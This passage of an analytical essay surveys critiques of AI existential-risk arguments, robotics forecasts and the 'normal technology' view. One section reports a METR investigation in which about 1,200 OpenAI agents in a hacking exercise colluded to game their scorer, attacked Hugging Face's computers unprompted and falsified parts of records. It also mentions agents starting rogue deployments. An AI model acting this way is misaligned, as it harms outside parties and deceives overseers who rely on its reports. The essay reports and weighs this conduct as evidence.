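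Cremer and Kemp also thought the field was too narrow to represent humanity. Its main centres were in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money came from a few very rich people. Open Philanthropy alone had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI by December 2021, though not all of that concerned existential risk. They included Kemp's own employer in this criticism, pointing out that Tallinn had co-founded it and that Musk sat on its advisory board.

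Cremer and Kemp's evidence about beliefs is weaker. They cited a 2007 survey in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men, but it was a survey of a transhumanist association, not of existential-risk researchers. The founders' warning also doesn't depend on the three beliefs. Price reached his threshold by counting the 8 billion people now alive, and Cremer and Kemp agreed that many moral theories condemn extinction. Their criticism is strongest against arguments that count future people to make a tiny risk outweigh a large present need.

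Part of the complaint about policy in "Democratising Risk" is now out of date. The paper noted that Ord recommended research on safe advanced AI but not delaying it, while the field was more willing to call for halts to dangerous biological research. It suggested that this might be because advanced AI is central to the techno-utopian future. Fifteen months later, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in advanced AI development. The paper's worry about extreme remedies has held up better. Bostrom had discussed worldwide surveillance as a defence against dangerous technologies, and an authoritarian government could take over such a system.

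In 2024 the Centre's own researchers included Cremer and Kemp's criticism in *An Anthology of Global Risk*. According to the chapter's highlights, the field's dominant approach serves elites who themselves add to existential risk.

### Gebru and Torres on seven ideologies

That year Timnit Gebru, a co-author of *Stochastic Parrots*, and the philosopher Émile Torres took the criticism further. They argued that so many companies were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any intellectual task a person can, because of seven overlapping ideologies, which they called TESCREAL after the initials.

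Transhumanism and longtermism are the first and last of the seven. Extropians were early transhumanists who hoped to overcome ageing and other limits. Singularitarians expect an intelligence explosion and hope to make it go well. Cosmists look forward to people merging with machines and spreading through space. Rationalism is a largely online movement devoted to clearer reasoning, and effective altruists use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good.

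Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, journalists' reports on projects and their funding, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Eugenics was the attempt to "improve" a population by controlling who had children. Its first wave began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. A second followed in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to alter people within a single generation. The word "transhumanism" dates from 1957, according to Globaia's guide to the paper, and Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised it, was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society.

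Gebru and Torres found that the seven movements share this ancestry and many of the same members. All seven promise a paradise and most fear an apocalypse, with AGI as the possible cause of both. They also found a preoccupation with IQ and quoted discriminatory remarks by prominent figures. They traced tens of billions of dollars in funding for the movements to current and former billionaires, including Tallinn, Musk and the investor Marc Andreessen. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, concludes that racism, sexism and similar attitudes "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI".

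Quotations can show what the people quoted believe, but it would take a survey to show how common a belief is among thousands of engineers. The paper's evidence for overlapping people and money is better, though it doesn't prove that ideology drives the race. A company can sell a general-purpose program to almost every business in the world, and those sales alone are enough reason to want one. Chinese companies build such programs too, and it would help to know whether the same ideas motivate people there.

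Grouping Tallinn with Andreessen also hides an important disagreement about AI risk. Tallinn's institute asked for a pause in AI development, while Andreessen's firm supplied some of the House of Lords committee's evidence that warnings of existential risk are a distraction. Torres has written that the two sides' visions of the future are "more or less identical", which may be true of the far future.

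Gebru and Torres's best argument, which does not depend on this history, is that nobody can design a complete safety test for a system with no defined purpose. A hospital can test a program that reads chest X-rays against thousands of X-rays with known diagnoses, but no such set exists for a program meant to do everything. Developers can still test that program for particular dangers, such as helping someone make a weapon, but they may not think to test for the danger that matters. Many people who fear extinction from AI would agree with this argument.

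### Ahmed and colleagues on a self-sustaining community

Shazeda Ahmed, who trained in information studies at Berkeley, and her colleagues published their study in the same special issue of the journal *First Monday*. Hendrix (2024) reported in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the issue's editors argued that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science.

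Ahmed and her colleagues asked how people who work on AI safety build and maintain their community. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* covers four activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. The researchers found that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The community's recruitment and research reinforce each other.

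A student might read *Superintelligence* with a university club, find a forum where people forecast AI's arrival, and take advice there to work on safety at an AI company. Her research might then appear on the forum and persuade another student. Money speeds this up, and in 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for many such projects through the FTX Future Fund. The fund closed when his company went bankrupt, but the community carried on.

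This describes a mechanism well, but most academic fields also recruit students, award prizes and teach their methods. Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine the AI ethics community in similar depth, so their study can't show that AI safety is unusually closed. A description of the podcast *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* makes a stronger claim, that the AI safety community is "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency". Testing this would require checking whether members' alarm also responds to outside evidence and falls when a predicted danger fails to appear.

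*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, provides some evidence of disagreement inside the community. Many thought the main threat was a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer met more opposition to such standard views than expected. Seventeen people are too few to measure how common dissent is, and a community can argue about details while taking its main assumptions for granted.

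### When an idea's origin matters

People have often found true things for bad reasons. Galton also developed the statistics of correlation, and two later eugenicists, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, did much to establish the p-value. Hoes and Gilardi used p-values to test the distraction argument, and nobody has to reject their results because of Fisher's beliefs about heredity, since anyone can check the mathematics without sharing them. Likewise, the furniture factory argument depends on whether a capable machine with a bad objective would do harm, not on what Bostrom or Tallinn hope for in the year 3000.

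Where a claim comes from matters more when we have to take someone's word for it. A reader can follow the six steps in Carlsmith's estimate, but cannot check why he gave one of them 40% rather than 4%. If ten forecasters each put the risk at 10% after reading the same books and forums, their agreement may be only slightly stronger evidence than a single forecast. Ahmed's study gives a reason to suspect that this is happening.

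Discounting the ten forecasts leaves us knowing less about whether the danger is large or small, but it doesn't reduce the danger itself. The same discount applies to critics who read each other's work and seek funding from the same foundations.

### From 233 records to 81 papers

In *AI going rogue?* (January 2026), Jascha Bareis, Clemens Ackerl and Reinhard Heil, who study how societies assess new technologies, reviewed the arguments in academic work on AI and existential risk. They expected peer-reviewed work to contain the most careful arguments, so they searched two large academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science. They looked for works that combined AI with phrases such as "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" and "human extinction", or that mentioned "rogue" or uncontrollable AI.

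| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Search on 27 September 2024 | | 233 |
| Removing duplicates | 45 | 188 |
| Checking abstracts for relevance | 78 | 110 |
| Reading the papers | 29 | 81 |

At least two of the three researchers read each of the final papers and filled in a standard form, called a coding sheet. They recorded how the paper defined AI and linked it to existential risk, how it treated dates and probabilities, and which economic, material and political conditions it discussed.

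### What the review found

Many of the papers described AI as a competitor to human beings and measured its progress by games and tests, from chess to a set of very hard questions called Humanity's Last Exam. Bareis and colleagues thought that such names suggest a threat, and that authors too easily infer general ability from success in one test. The best models now answer most of the exam's questions, which is evidence of real ability but not of how they will use it.

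Many of the papers went further and linked loss of control to consciousness, self-awareness or free will. One divided history into the periods before and after machines become self-conscious. Another predicted that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its "own mortality". Richardson had warned against personifying machines in this way, and the founders had tried to avoid it. The link to consciousness weakens these papers' case, because the danger that Dafoe and Russell described doesn't require it.

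Authors also tended to switch from "AI" to "AGI" without saying what AGI is or how anyone would recognise it. Some expected it to appear suddenly. Torres, for example, wrote about the dangers of AGI in a 2019 article, years before the TESCREAL paper, and thought AGI might be only a "momentary flash" on the way to superintelligence.

Probabilities and dates were very common in this research. One author argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Another proposed a threshold based on a 5% chance that someone would create powerful AI. Several papers relied on the same survey, in which experts gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. Bareis and colleagues argued that figures like these make a guess look objective and turn its author into an expert. The figures also create pressure to act, because once a risk is stated as 5%, it seems that someone must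 reduce it.

Researchers on existential risk had already criticised their own field's numerical estimates. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, made four suggestions for improving them. Beard and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods...*, reviewed how researchers estimate these risks and found that the field often cited badly made estimates when better ones existed. These researchers wanted to improve the estimates rather than abandon them. That seems right, because words can mislead too. Two readers may take "plausible" to mean 1% and 60% without noticing that they disagree.

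The most striking gap was that almost none of the papers discussed who would own the AI, where its chips and electricity would come from, or what governments would do. Most assumed that its abilities would keep growing. Bareis and colleagues found a few exceptions. Thorstad argued that the limits of chip-making would slow progress, and another author compared runaway AI to companies that already manipulate people for profit.

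### Speculative ethics and wishful worries

Bareis and colleagues used two ideas from other scholars to explain what was wrong with such arguments. One was "speculative ethics", which the philosopher Alfred Nordmann described in a critique of debates about nanotechnology. Someone begins with "if this technology were possible, it would have terrible consequences", and soon discusses the consequences as though the technology were on its way, although nobody has shown that it will work.

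The historian David Brock uses the term "wishful worries" for problems that "it would be nice to have", unlike the actual agonies of the present. One example is wondering how people will fill their days once robots do all the work, whereas a warehouse worker who may lose her job next month has a present problem.

Nordmann's warning is sound, and Winfield had complained about the same mistake, but anyone who states every "if" and estimates its probability, as Carlsmith did, avoids it. Brock's phrase fits extinction less well because nobody would enjoy that outcome, even though it would be nice to have machines capable enough to raise the question and a company may enjoy hinting that it has them.

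Bareis and colleagues concluded that scenarios of existential risk from AI were closer to wishful worries than to futures policymakers must prioritize. Their method can't support that conclusion, because they examined how people argue that the danger exists, not the danger itself. They also stated, without testing this, that attention to one future always takes resources from other problems.

### The checklist, tried on the founders

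The most useful part of the review is a list of questions to ask about any warning. The table lists them in condensed form, applied to the case that Price and Tallinn made in 2012 and 2013.

| Question | Price and Tallinn's argument |
|---|---|
| Do the authors judge AI by games and tests against people? | Yes, in part. They cited chess and trivia games. |
| Do they treat the machine as human or conscious? | Mostly not. The factory controller needs no feelings. |
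| Do they treat superhuman ability as inevitable? | Nearly. They expected machines to overtake people sooner or later, but did not know when. |
| Do they say what would prove that people had lost control? | Only loosely. Computers would direct resources to their own goals. |
| Do they present the risk as something they can calculate? | No. They gave no probability. |
| Do they discuss owners, infrastructure and regulation? | Hardly at all. |
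| Do they have a personal, financial or political interest? | Tallinn later invested in Anthropic, but also paid for work on controlling AI. |

The exercise reveals a real weakness, since Price never explained why the factory's owners would let the machine take over resources they also needed, or why a government would not stop it. But the answers don't add up to a score, and the question about interests applies equally to a company that calls its product safe.

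### What the search missed

Bareis and colleagues wrote "many" and "almost no" instead of giving numbers, and it matters whether 25 or 65 of the 81 papers relied on consciousness. They also didn't report how often two readers of the same paper agreed. They did publish the list of papers, so another team could count them.

A larger problem is that the review excluded preprints, which researchers post online before peer review. Technical work on AI often appears as preprints or at conferences, and although the review included a few conference papers, its search phrases would miss many others. An engineer who tests whether a model hides its mistakes may write about "deception" or "misalignment" and never mention extinction. Carlsmith's report, one of the most detailed arguments for the danger, was not a journal article either.

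Researchers worried about existential risk have done much of their intellectual work outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that this freed them from academia's drawbacks but may have deprived them of some of its strengths. A search of academic databases may therefore find the field's weaker work. Bareis and colleagues acknowledged that critics also write outside the academic literature, and Swoboda and colleagues thought that scepticism had received little rigorous treatment within it.

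The review's search is also out of date. It ended more than a year before the review was published, and before the journal version of Kasirzadeh's work on accumulative risk, which is largely about institutions, came out. By the end of 2026, it was missing more than two years of tests on far more capable systems.

### Two waterworks

Even so, the gap the review found is serious. Two cities might use the same AI model to manage their water supply, but in the first an engineer has to approve the changes the model recommends, while in the second the model opens and closes the valves itself. If the model proposes something dangerous once in every 1,000 decisions and the engineer catches nine out of ten of these, the first city makes a dangerous change once in 10,000 decisions, and the second does so ten times as often. An author who considers only the model's abilities will give both cities the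 same risk.

The protection the engineer provides may not last. If the first city cuts its staff, one tired person may end up approving hundreds of recommendations an hour and catch almost no errors. A paper about the danger of such a model should therefore say who will check its decisions and why they will keep doing so.

Bareis and colleagues seem to expect that details like these will mostly make the warnings less plausible. Some do, because chips and power stations take years to build. Others make the warnings more plausible, because a company that fears its rivals may remove the engineer to save time. The founders' critics and defenders both need to describe the institutions they rely on.

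Some philosophers who take existential risk seriously would welcome a broader approach. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the simple view that AI safety means preventing or reducing any harm from AI systems, and reject defining it by future catastrophes. Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein had earlier written one of the papers that Bareis and colleagues criticised for speculative probabilities. On the broader definition, both waterworks are a proper subject for safety research, whether or not anyone expects the model to threaten humanity.

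## Robots, software agents and the roboticists' forecasts, 2025 and 2026

The social scientists examined how people argue about the danger. Many of the roboticists' objections are easier to check, because they were claims about what machines would be able to do, and by the end of 2026 there was a good deal of evidence on three of them:

- General ability like a person's is decades or centuries away.
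- A machine needs a body to do serious harm.
- A machine that wants nothing cannot pursue a harmful goal.

People often treat evidence about one kind of AI as evidence about the others. A robot that can't button a shirt makes AI as a whole look weak, but chess programs can't button a shirt either, and they beat every grandmaster.

### Robots in 2026

In August 2026 a Chinese robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record, and then crashed, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Delicate work, such as using tweezers, was still difficult for robots.

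In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) looked for evidence beyond such demonstrations. For each task they considered the best robot of any shape, leaving out machines that follow a fixed script or have a remote operator. Robots that only had to navigate were already in commercial use, delivering food in several cities and carrying goods through warehouses, but most robots that had to handle objects were still in the laboratory.

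| Task | Stage in February 2026 | Best results |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied goods in a warehouse | Commercial use | Over 99% reliable, close to human speed |
| Sorting parcels on a conveyor belt | Works in the laboratory | About 95% accurate, four times slower than a person |
| Threading shoelaces | Severe limits in the laboratory | 83% success, five times slower than a person |
| Connecting cables inside a computer case | Severe limits in the laboratory | No robot had tried the whole task |
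| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | A robot positioned planks and a person did the screwing |

Robots can partly make up for being slow by working longer hours. A robot that works at a quarter of a person's speed for 20 hours a day does as much as a person does in five hours. Rivière and Denain thought the main obstacle was getting a robot to use a skill on new objects in new places. One robot could open a lockbox and a door with a key, but its makers did not show it opening other lockboxes or doors. Warehouse operators can arrange the shelves to suit a robot and send someone when it gets stuck, but homes are harder because the objects in them keep changing.

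Folding laundry and tidying were the most promising household tasks, because robots had done both in homes they had not seen before. But robots succeeded in only 12% of household tasks overall, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field. Wolpert's 2013 remark that no robot had the dexterity of a five-year-old would still have been fair.

These results support the 2023 argument by Richards and his co-authors that a superintelligence would need people to mine its metals and repair its power stations. A robot that needs help to put up a shelf is far from being able to run a copper mine. The results are much weaker evidence about harm that a machine could do without handling physical objects.

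### Why hands are hard

In September 2025 Brooks published *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, explaining why he expected robots' hands to stay clumsy. Figure and Tesla, which build humanoid robots, planned to train them on videos of people doing everyday tasks. Brooks argued that this leaves out the sense of touch. A video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press or whether a glass has begun to slip.

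He described an experiment in a Swedish laboratory, where a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. Researchers then numbed her fingertips and asked her to do it again. She could see as well as before and still feel forces in the rest of her hand, but she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger, which is far more than any robot hand has.

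The companies hoped to repeat the success of programs that had learned to recognise speech, label pictures and write text from huge numbers of examples. Brooks replied that engineers had prepared those examples carefully. Speech programs learned from sound that engineers had processed with techniques from the telephone industry, which had spent decades finding out what a listener needs to hear. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back. He also thought the robots' programs were learning the wrong thing, a direct link from what the robot senses to what it does next. People seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go.

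One reader objected that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that she manages remarkably well but could not do much of the work that companies promise their humanoid robots will do, such as reaching into a bag without looking and pulling out the right object.

This is a good argument against training on video alone. It is less persuasive as a forecast, because companies can add touch sensors. Brooks described a team at MIT that was collecting touch data with a robot hand attached to a glove. He also has a commercial interest, because his company sells wheeled warehouse robots, and investors had asked him why he bothered when humanoids would soon take over most jobs.

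Brooks wrote that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. But Rivière and Denain report that the battery maker CATL has humanoids plugging flexible cables into battery packs, and that the company claims 99% reliability at human speed. If those robots are profitable, his forecast proved wrong within months. A robot that repeats one factory job is still far from the all-purpose worker the industry is selling.

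Walking robots are also dangerous when they fall. Doubling a robot's height, width and depth makes it eight times as heavy. Brooks calculated that its motors must then put at least eight times as much energy into keeping it upright, and a leg that swings free in a fall can deliver that energy to anyone nearby. He advised people to stay three metres away from a full-sized walking robot.

Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagined a care home in 2036 where humanoids fetch coffee and change sheets while the staff sit and talk with residents. They thought this would remain fiction unless engineers made robots safe. Physical care, such as helping an old man out of bed, has to be done at close range. Richardson's worry that machines will replace carers is therefore more urgent for conversation, which software can already imitate, than for lifting and washing.

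### Scoring the forecasts

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a long list of dated forecasts about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that they had held up well and that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. In August, he settled seven more before their dates arrived, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. That left 19 open, including five about things he did not expect before 2050.

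| Forecast from 2018 | Date | Position in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A new "next big thing" in AI | 2023 to 2027 | Correct: language models, in 2023 |
| A talking assistant with a long memory, in general use | 2025 | Too early, in Brooks's view |
| A laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | No demonstration yet |
| A robot that carries parcels from the van into the house, in use | Not before 2028 | Brooks counts it as correct |
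| A robot that helps old people wash, use the toilet and get out of bed | Not before 2028 | Brooks counts it as correct |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Brooks counts it as correct |
| Dexterous robot hands, generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Open |
| An AI system with an ongoing existence like a mouse's | Not before 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog | Not before 2048 | Open |

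The forecasts about robots are a success, because many people thought them absurdly gloomy in 2018. But most give only an earliest date, so a late arrival can't prove them wrong. Brooks would be just as right if robots first helped old people to wash in 2100 as in 2028.

Brooks also judges his own forecasts. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi service would take passengers between any two points they chose, even within part of a major US city, before 2032. Waymo appears to do this already. Brooks says its service isn't what people were promising, because staff can send the cars instructions remotely and gig workers come to shut doors that passengers leave open.

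He has a good example in the power cut that turned off traffic lights across San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm. So many cars asked at once that the staff fell behind, and stationary cars blocked the junctions. Until then, much of the human work behind the service had been invisible, which Atanasoski and Vora had argued was true of robots in general. A stricter judge might still mark the forecast wrong, since passengers can already order a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

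In 2014 Brooks claimed that nobody need worry about malevolent AI for a few hundred years, but that claim is not on the list. His good record on robots gives us some reason to trust him about robots, but little reason to trust him about malevolent AI.

### General ability came from text

In his 2018 list, Brooks correctly predicted when the next big thing in AI would arrive and that its main idea would be one researchers had already published. But he admits that he had "no idea it would be LLMs" (large language models), and he did not know that the advance would undermine one of his own objections.

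In 2014 Brooks argued that AI was stuck on symbol grounding, the problem of connecting words to the things they stand for. Many researchers expected the solution to involve a body. Alan Turing had suggested in 1948 that a machine might need to "roam the countryside" to find things out for itself, though he thought it too difficult to build one at the time. Brooks now accepts that language models became fluent, and able to answer general questions, with "none of the long expected grounding" in experience of the world. He called the change "head spinning".

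Brooks still thinks language models have a serious flaw, because they produce text that sounds like an answer whether or not it is true. When he first asked ChatGPT for help with a program for an Apple computer, it gave him convincing names for functions that did not exist. He expects the most useful work of the next ten years to be on controls that keep the models within limits. He praised the latest coding assistants as an example, but called programming a "narrow" field.

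That word is misleading, because an AI system that can write and run programs can use them to do many other things. Stanford HAI reports that the best software's success rate on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, rose from roughly 12% to 66.3% in 2025, bringing it within 6 percentage points of human performance. Robots failed at almost nine in ten household tasks that same year.

In 2026 AI systems also proved or disproved conjectures that mathematicians had been unable to settle for decades, and did a growing share of research. Wolpert had thought it "highly ambitious" to expect a machine close to human creative intelligence by 2063. If solving famous open problems counts as creative reasoning, machines reached that level 37 years before that date, at least in mathematics. The question is still open if creativity also means choosing which problems are worth solving, or being good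 at everything a creative person does. Wolpert was right that programs would become good at recognising speech and pictures before they became good at reasoning, but he overestimated how long the second step would take.

Winfield forecast that robots would not be smarter than people by 2029. With three years left, the forecast looks safe for machines that have to cook dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen, but it has already failed for software in some kinds of mathematics. The forecasts are hard to score because, as Winfield himself said, people have several kinds of intelligence.

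Brooks's remaining forecasts about AI have a similar problem. To pass his test for mouse-level intelligence, a system must live through one day after another and carry its experience forward. A program could prove a great theorem and still fail that test. The date he gives for passing it may turn out to be right, but it is little guide to how much damage a program could do before then.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

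In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps using computers and other tools. Each agent had to break into a practice system and bring back a piece of data as proof. Some exercises were impossible because their designers had made mistakes.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. On 11 July, although nobody at OpenAI had asked them to, they began to attack the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other people to use. About 700 agents joined in.

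Agents given impossible exercises had been looking for another way to pass. Within hours they had worked out the data they were supposed to capture. But they had concluded that the automatic scorer would check how they got it, so they started several large joint projects to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of these projects. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put the check into operation, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

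According to The Decoder, OpenAI initially reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions. METR instead inferred that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. "Wanted" here refers to the goal that best explains what the agents wrote and did, whether or not they feel anything. Some agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. At least one judged it malicious and refused.

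The agents also organised themselves. One handed out hundreds of jobs, and others passed on parts of those jobs. Some ran experiments that could have ruined their own scores to learn something useful to the rest.

Such behaviour is more likely in large groups of agents. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would think of attacking an outside company. A test of a single agent would almost certainly miss this, but if 1,200 agents decide independently, the chance that at least one thinks of it is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. If the agents can talk to each other, that one can suggest the attack and the rest need only agree.

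METR's account is detailed, but its figures are approximate and the motive is inferred from incomplete evidence. Three unpaid investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential information from their report, though METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The investigators had over a thousand very long records to read and gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable". Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the records METR examined.

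### What the break-in tells us

Brooks had allowed in 2014 that a dangerous machine might use "other tools" instead of hands, and these agents, which had no bodies, needed only a network connection for this attack. Anyone who still thinks harmful action requires a robot would need to explain why breaking into a company does not count as harmful action.

As far as METR could tell, the agents also weren't trying to harm Hugging Face. They were trying to get a passing score, and Hugging Face had computers that might help. OpenAI wanted to measure how well the agents could hack, but on the impossible exercises, trying to get a good mark didn't serve that purpose. Dafoe and Russell described this fault in 2016, and the hospital program that turns away difficult patients has it too.

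The break-in does not show that AI could wipe out humanity. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking task, so their skill at hacking is no surprise. They attacked a company's computers, not a power grid or a laboratory that handles viruses. They also depended on OpenAI for the computers they ran on, and their message traffic had fallen sharply by the end of 13 July, after many of their runs had ended. In Winfield's chain of "ifs", the break-in is evidence that a machine may pursue something harmful, but not that a machine can redesign itself into a superintelligence or that people would be unable to stop it.

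Evidence from earlier in the year is somewhat reassuring on that last point. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* assessed agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which they operate without permission, but could not make them very hard to shut down. That conclusion applied to the best systems in March and may not hold for later ones, and METR had not yet seen 1,200 agents working together.

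The incident also fits Brooks's more hopeful prediction that less capable machines would misbehave first and people would learn from them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had similar cases of agents escaping their test environments to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to keep a systematic record of these incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. Brooks's argument depends on companies doing something like this, because other people can learn little from an incident if only the company that caused it knows what went wrong.

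### AI as a normal technology

The best remaining case for slow change applies even if AI is powerful. Arvind Narayanan, who had changed his mind about the distraction argument, and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They used "normal" to mean that AI would be like electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it.

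They distinguished three stages that move at different speeds: inventing a method, making useful products and getting people to adopt them. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, when owners put a small motor on each machine, rearranged the building and changed how people worked. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic program likewise has to test it, train its doctors, connect it to old records and decide who is responsible when it makes a mistake. A more capable program shortens few of these tasks, and people can be expected to hand over work more slowly the more dangerous it is.

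Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that people who gave the warnings confused intelligence with power. They argued that even a brilliant system can do little if people limit what it can reach, monitor it and keep a way to stop it. They doubted that a machine would turn the world into paper clips, because a system that misread instructions so badly would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with a large one. They wanted governments to help society withstand accidents and attacks, and opposed drastic restrictions on AI based on probabilities that nobody could justify.

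AI's success in mathematics does not refute their argument, which makes it much better than a claim that machines will never be clever. The evidence on robots supports it, and so does Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream*, the November 2026 report of a panel that Michael Wooldridge chaired for Stanford's hundred-year study of AI. The report found that AI "is not yet paying its way", according to Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026). We would expect that if most organisations were still at the stage of the single big motor. The report also found that scaling, which means improving models with more computing power and data, was reaching its limits. That may slow future progress, but it did not prevent the advances of 2026.

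The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Their account of adoption explains why a careful hospital will take years to put an AI agent in charge of its wards. But Hugging Face had not put OpenAI's agents in charge of anything. The agents reached its computers over a network during a test. Slow adoption does much less to protect people from other people's AI systems than from the ones they choose to use.

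The incident gives mixed support to the essay's argument about early failures. The agents did fail in a test, before anyone had given them control of something important, and OpenAI found out. But the test was supposed to contain any failure, and the damage spread beyond it. OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents, which is one of the controls Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and the isolation failed. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that this was a failure of ordinary computer security, which engineers know how to improve. A critic could answer that one of the world's leading AI companies had every reason to get that security right and still failed.

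Another reply is that AI differs from electricity because electric motors could not redesign the factories they were installed in. If AI can do much of the work of testing products, rewriting old software and planning new buildings, adoption may go faster than it did in the past. It will still have to wait for things that thinking cannot speed up much, such as clinical trials, court cases and the curing of concrete.

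Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view has a limit. In late 2025 they and the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI taking over its own development within a few years, published a joint statement. Both sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built a system far more general than any at the time, and that such a system would not be normal if people deployed it soon. They still disagree about how soon that could happen. Until it does, *AI as Normal Technology* gives good reasons to expect that factories, hospitals and power stations will change slowly. But other people's AI agents can attack a water company's computers even if the company has never bought an agent itself.

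## The distraction argument in autumn 2026

Two weeks after METR published its findings on the Hugging Face break-in, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

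As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on preventing misalignment, wrote that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

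Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other that Saturday. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a plan for slowing down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk welcomed it. By then the critics had begun to reply.

### Denying the danger or disputing its share

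People who called the warnings a distraction disagreed about whether the warnings were true. The writer Richard Seymour thought they were false. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), he argued that a language model is a fixed function that runs whenever someone uses it, and that it has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. Researchers may say that it has a "goal" because the word helps them predict what it will do in tests. Seymour accused the doomsayers of treating this description as a real cause that could give rise to further goals, such as staying switched on.

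Seymour is right that a description that works in tests may fail elsewhere. A program that tries hard to pass an exam need not care about its own survival. But the danger that Dafoe and Russell described doesn't depend on AI having inner wishes, and OpenAI's agents attacked a company's computers whether or not their goals were real in Seymour's sense. Those agents also kept their projects going for days by leaving each other messages, so the model's lack of a lasting self offered little protection.

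In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI hype, rejected a narrower claim, telling readers not to worry that humanity might be gone in five years. He thought AI was already doing harm and that the constant focus on doom had made matters worse. But he defended Coxon against people spreading lies about his career, and thought Coxon was well placed to report what staff at the two companies believed.

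The science writer Philip Ball accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he complained that nobody had asked Hubinger where his 10% figure came from. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face attack, which anyone could have read about in the news. A month later, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argued that the framing mattered more than the numbers, because the industry had set the terms of the debate and journalists assumed that the people who build AI know best what it will do.

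Ball's complaint about the number is fair. Carlsmith had at least shown the steps behind his estimate, while Hubinger gave his in a social media post without showing any. Hubinger's figure for the next ten years was about as high as Carlsmith's revised figure for the period up to 2070.

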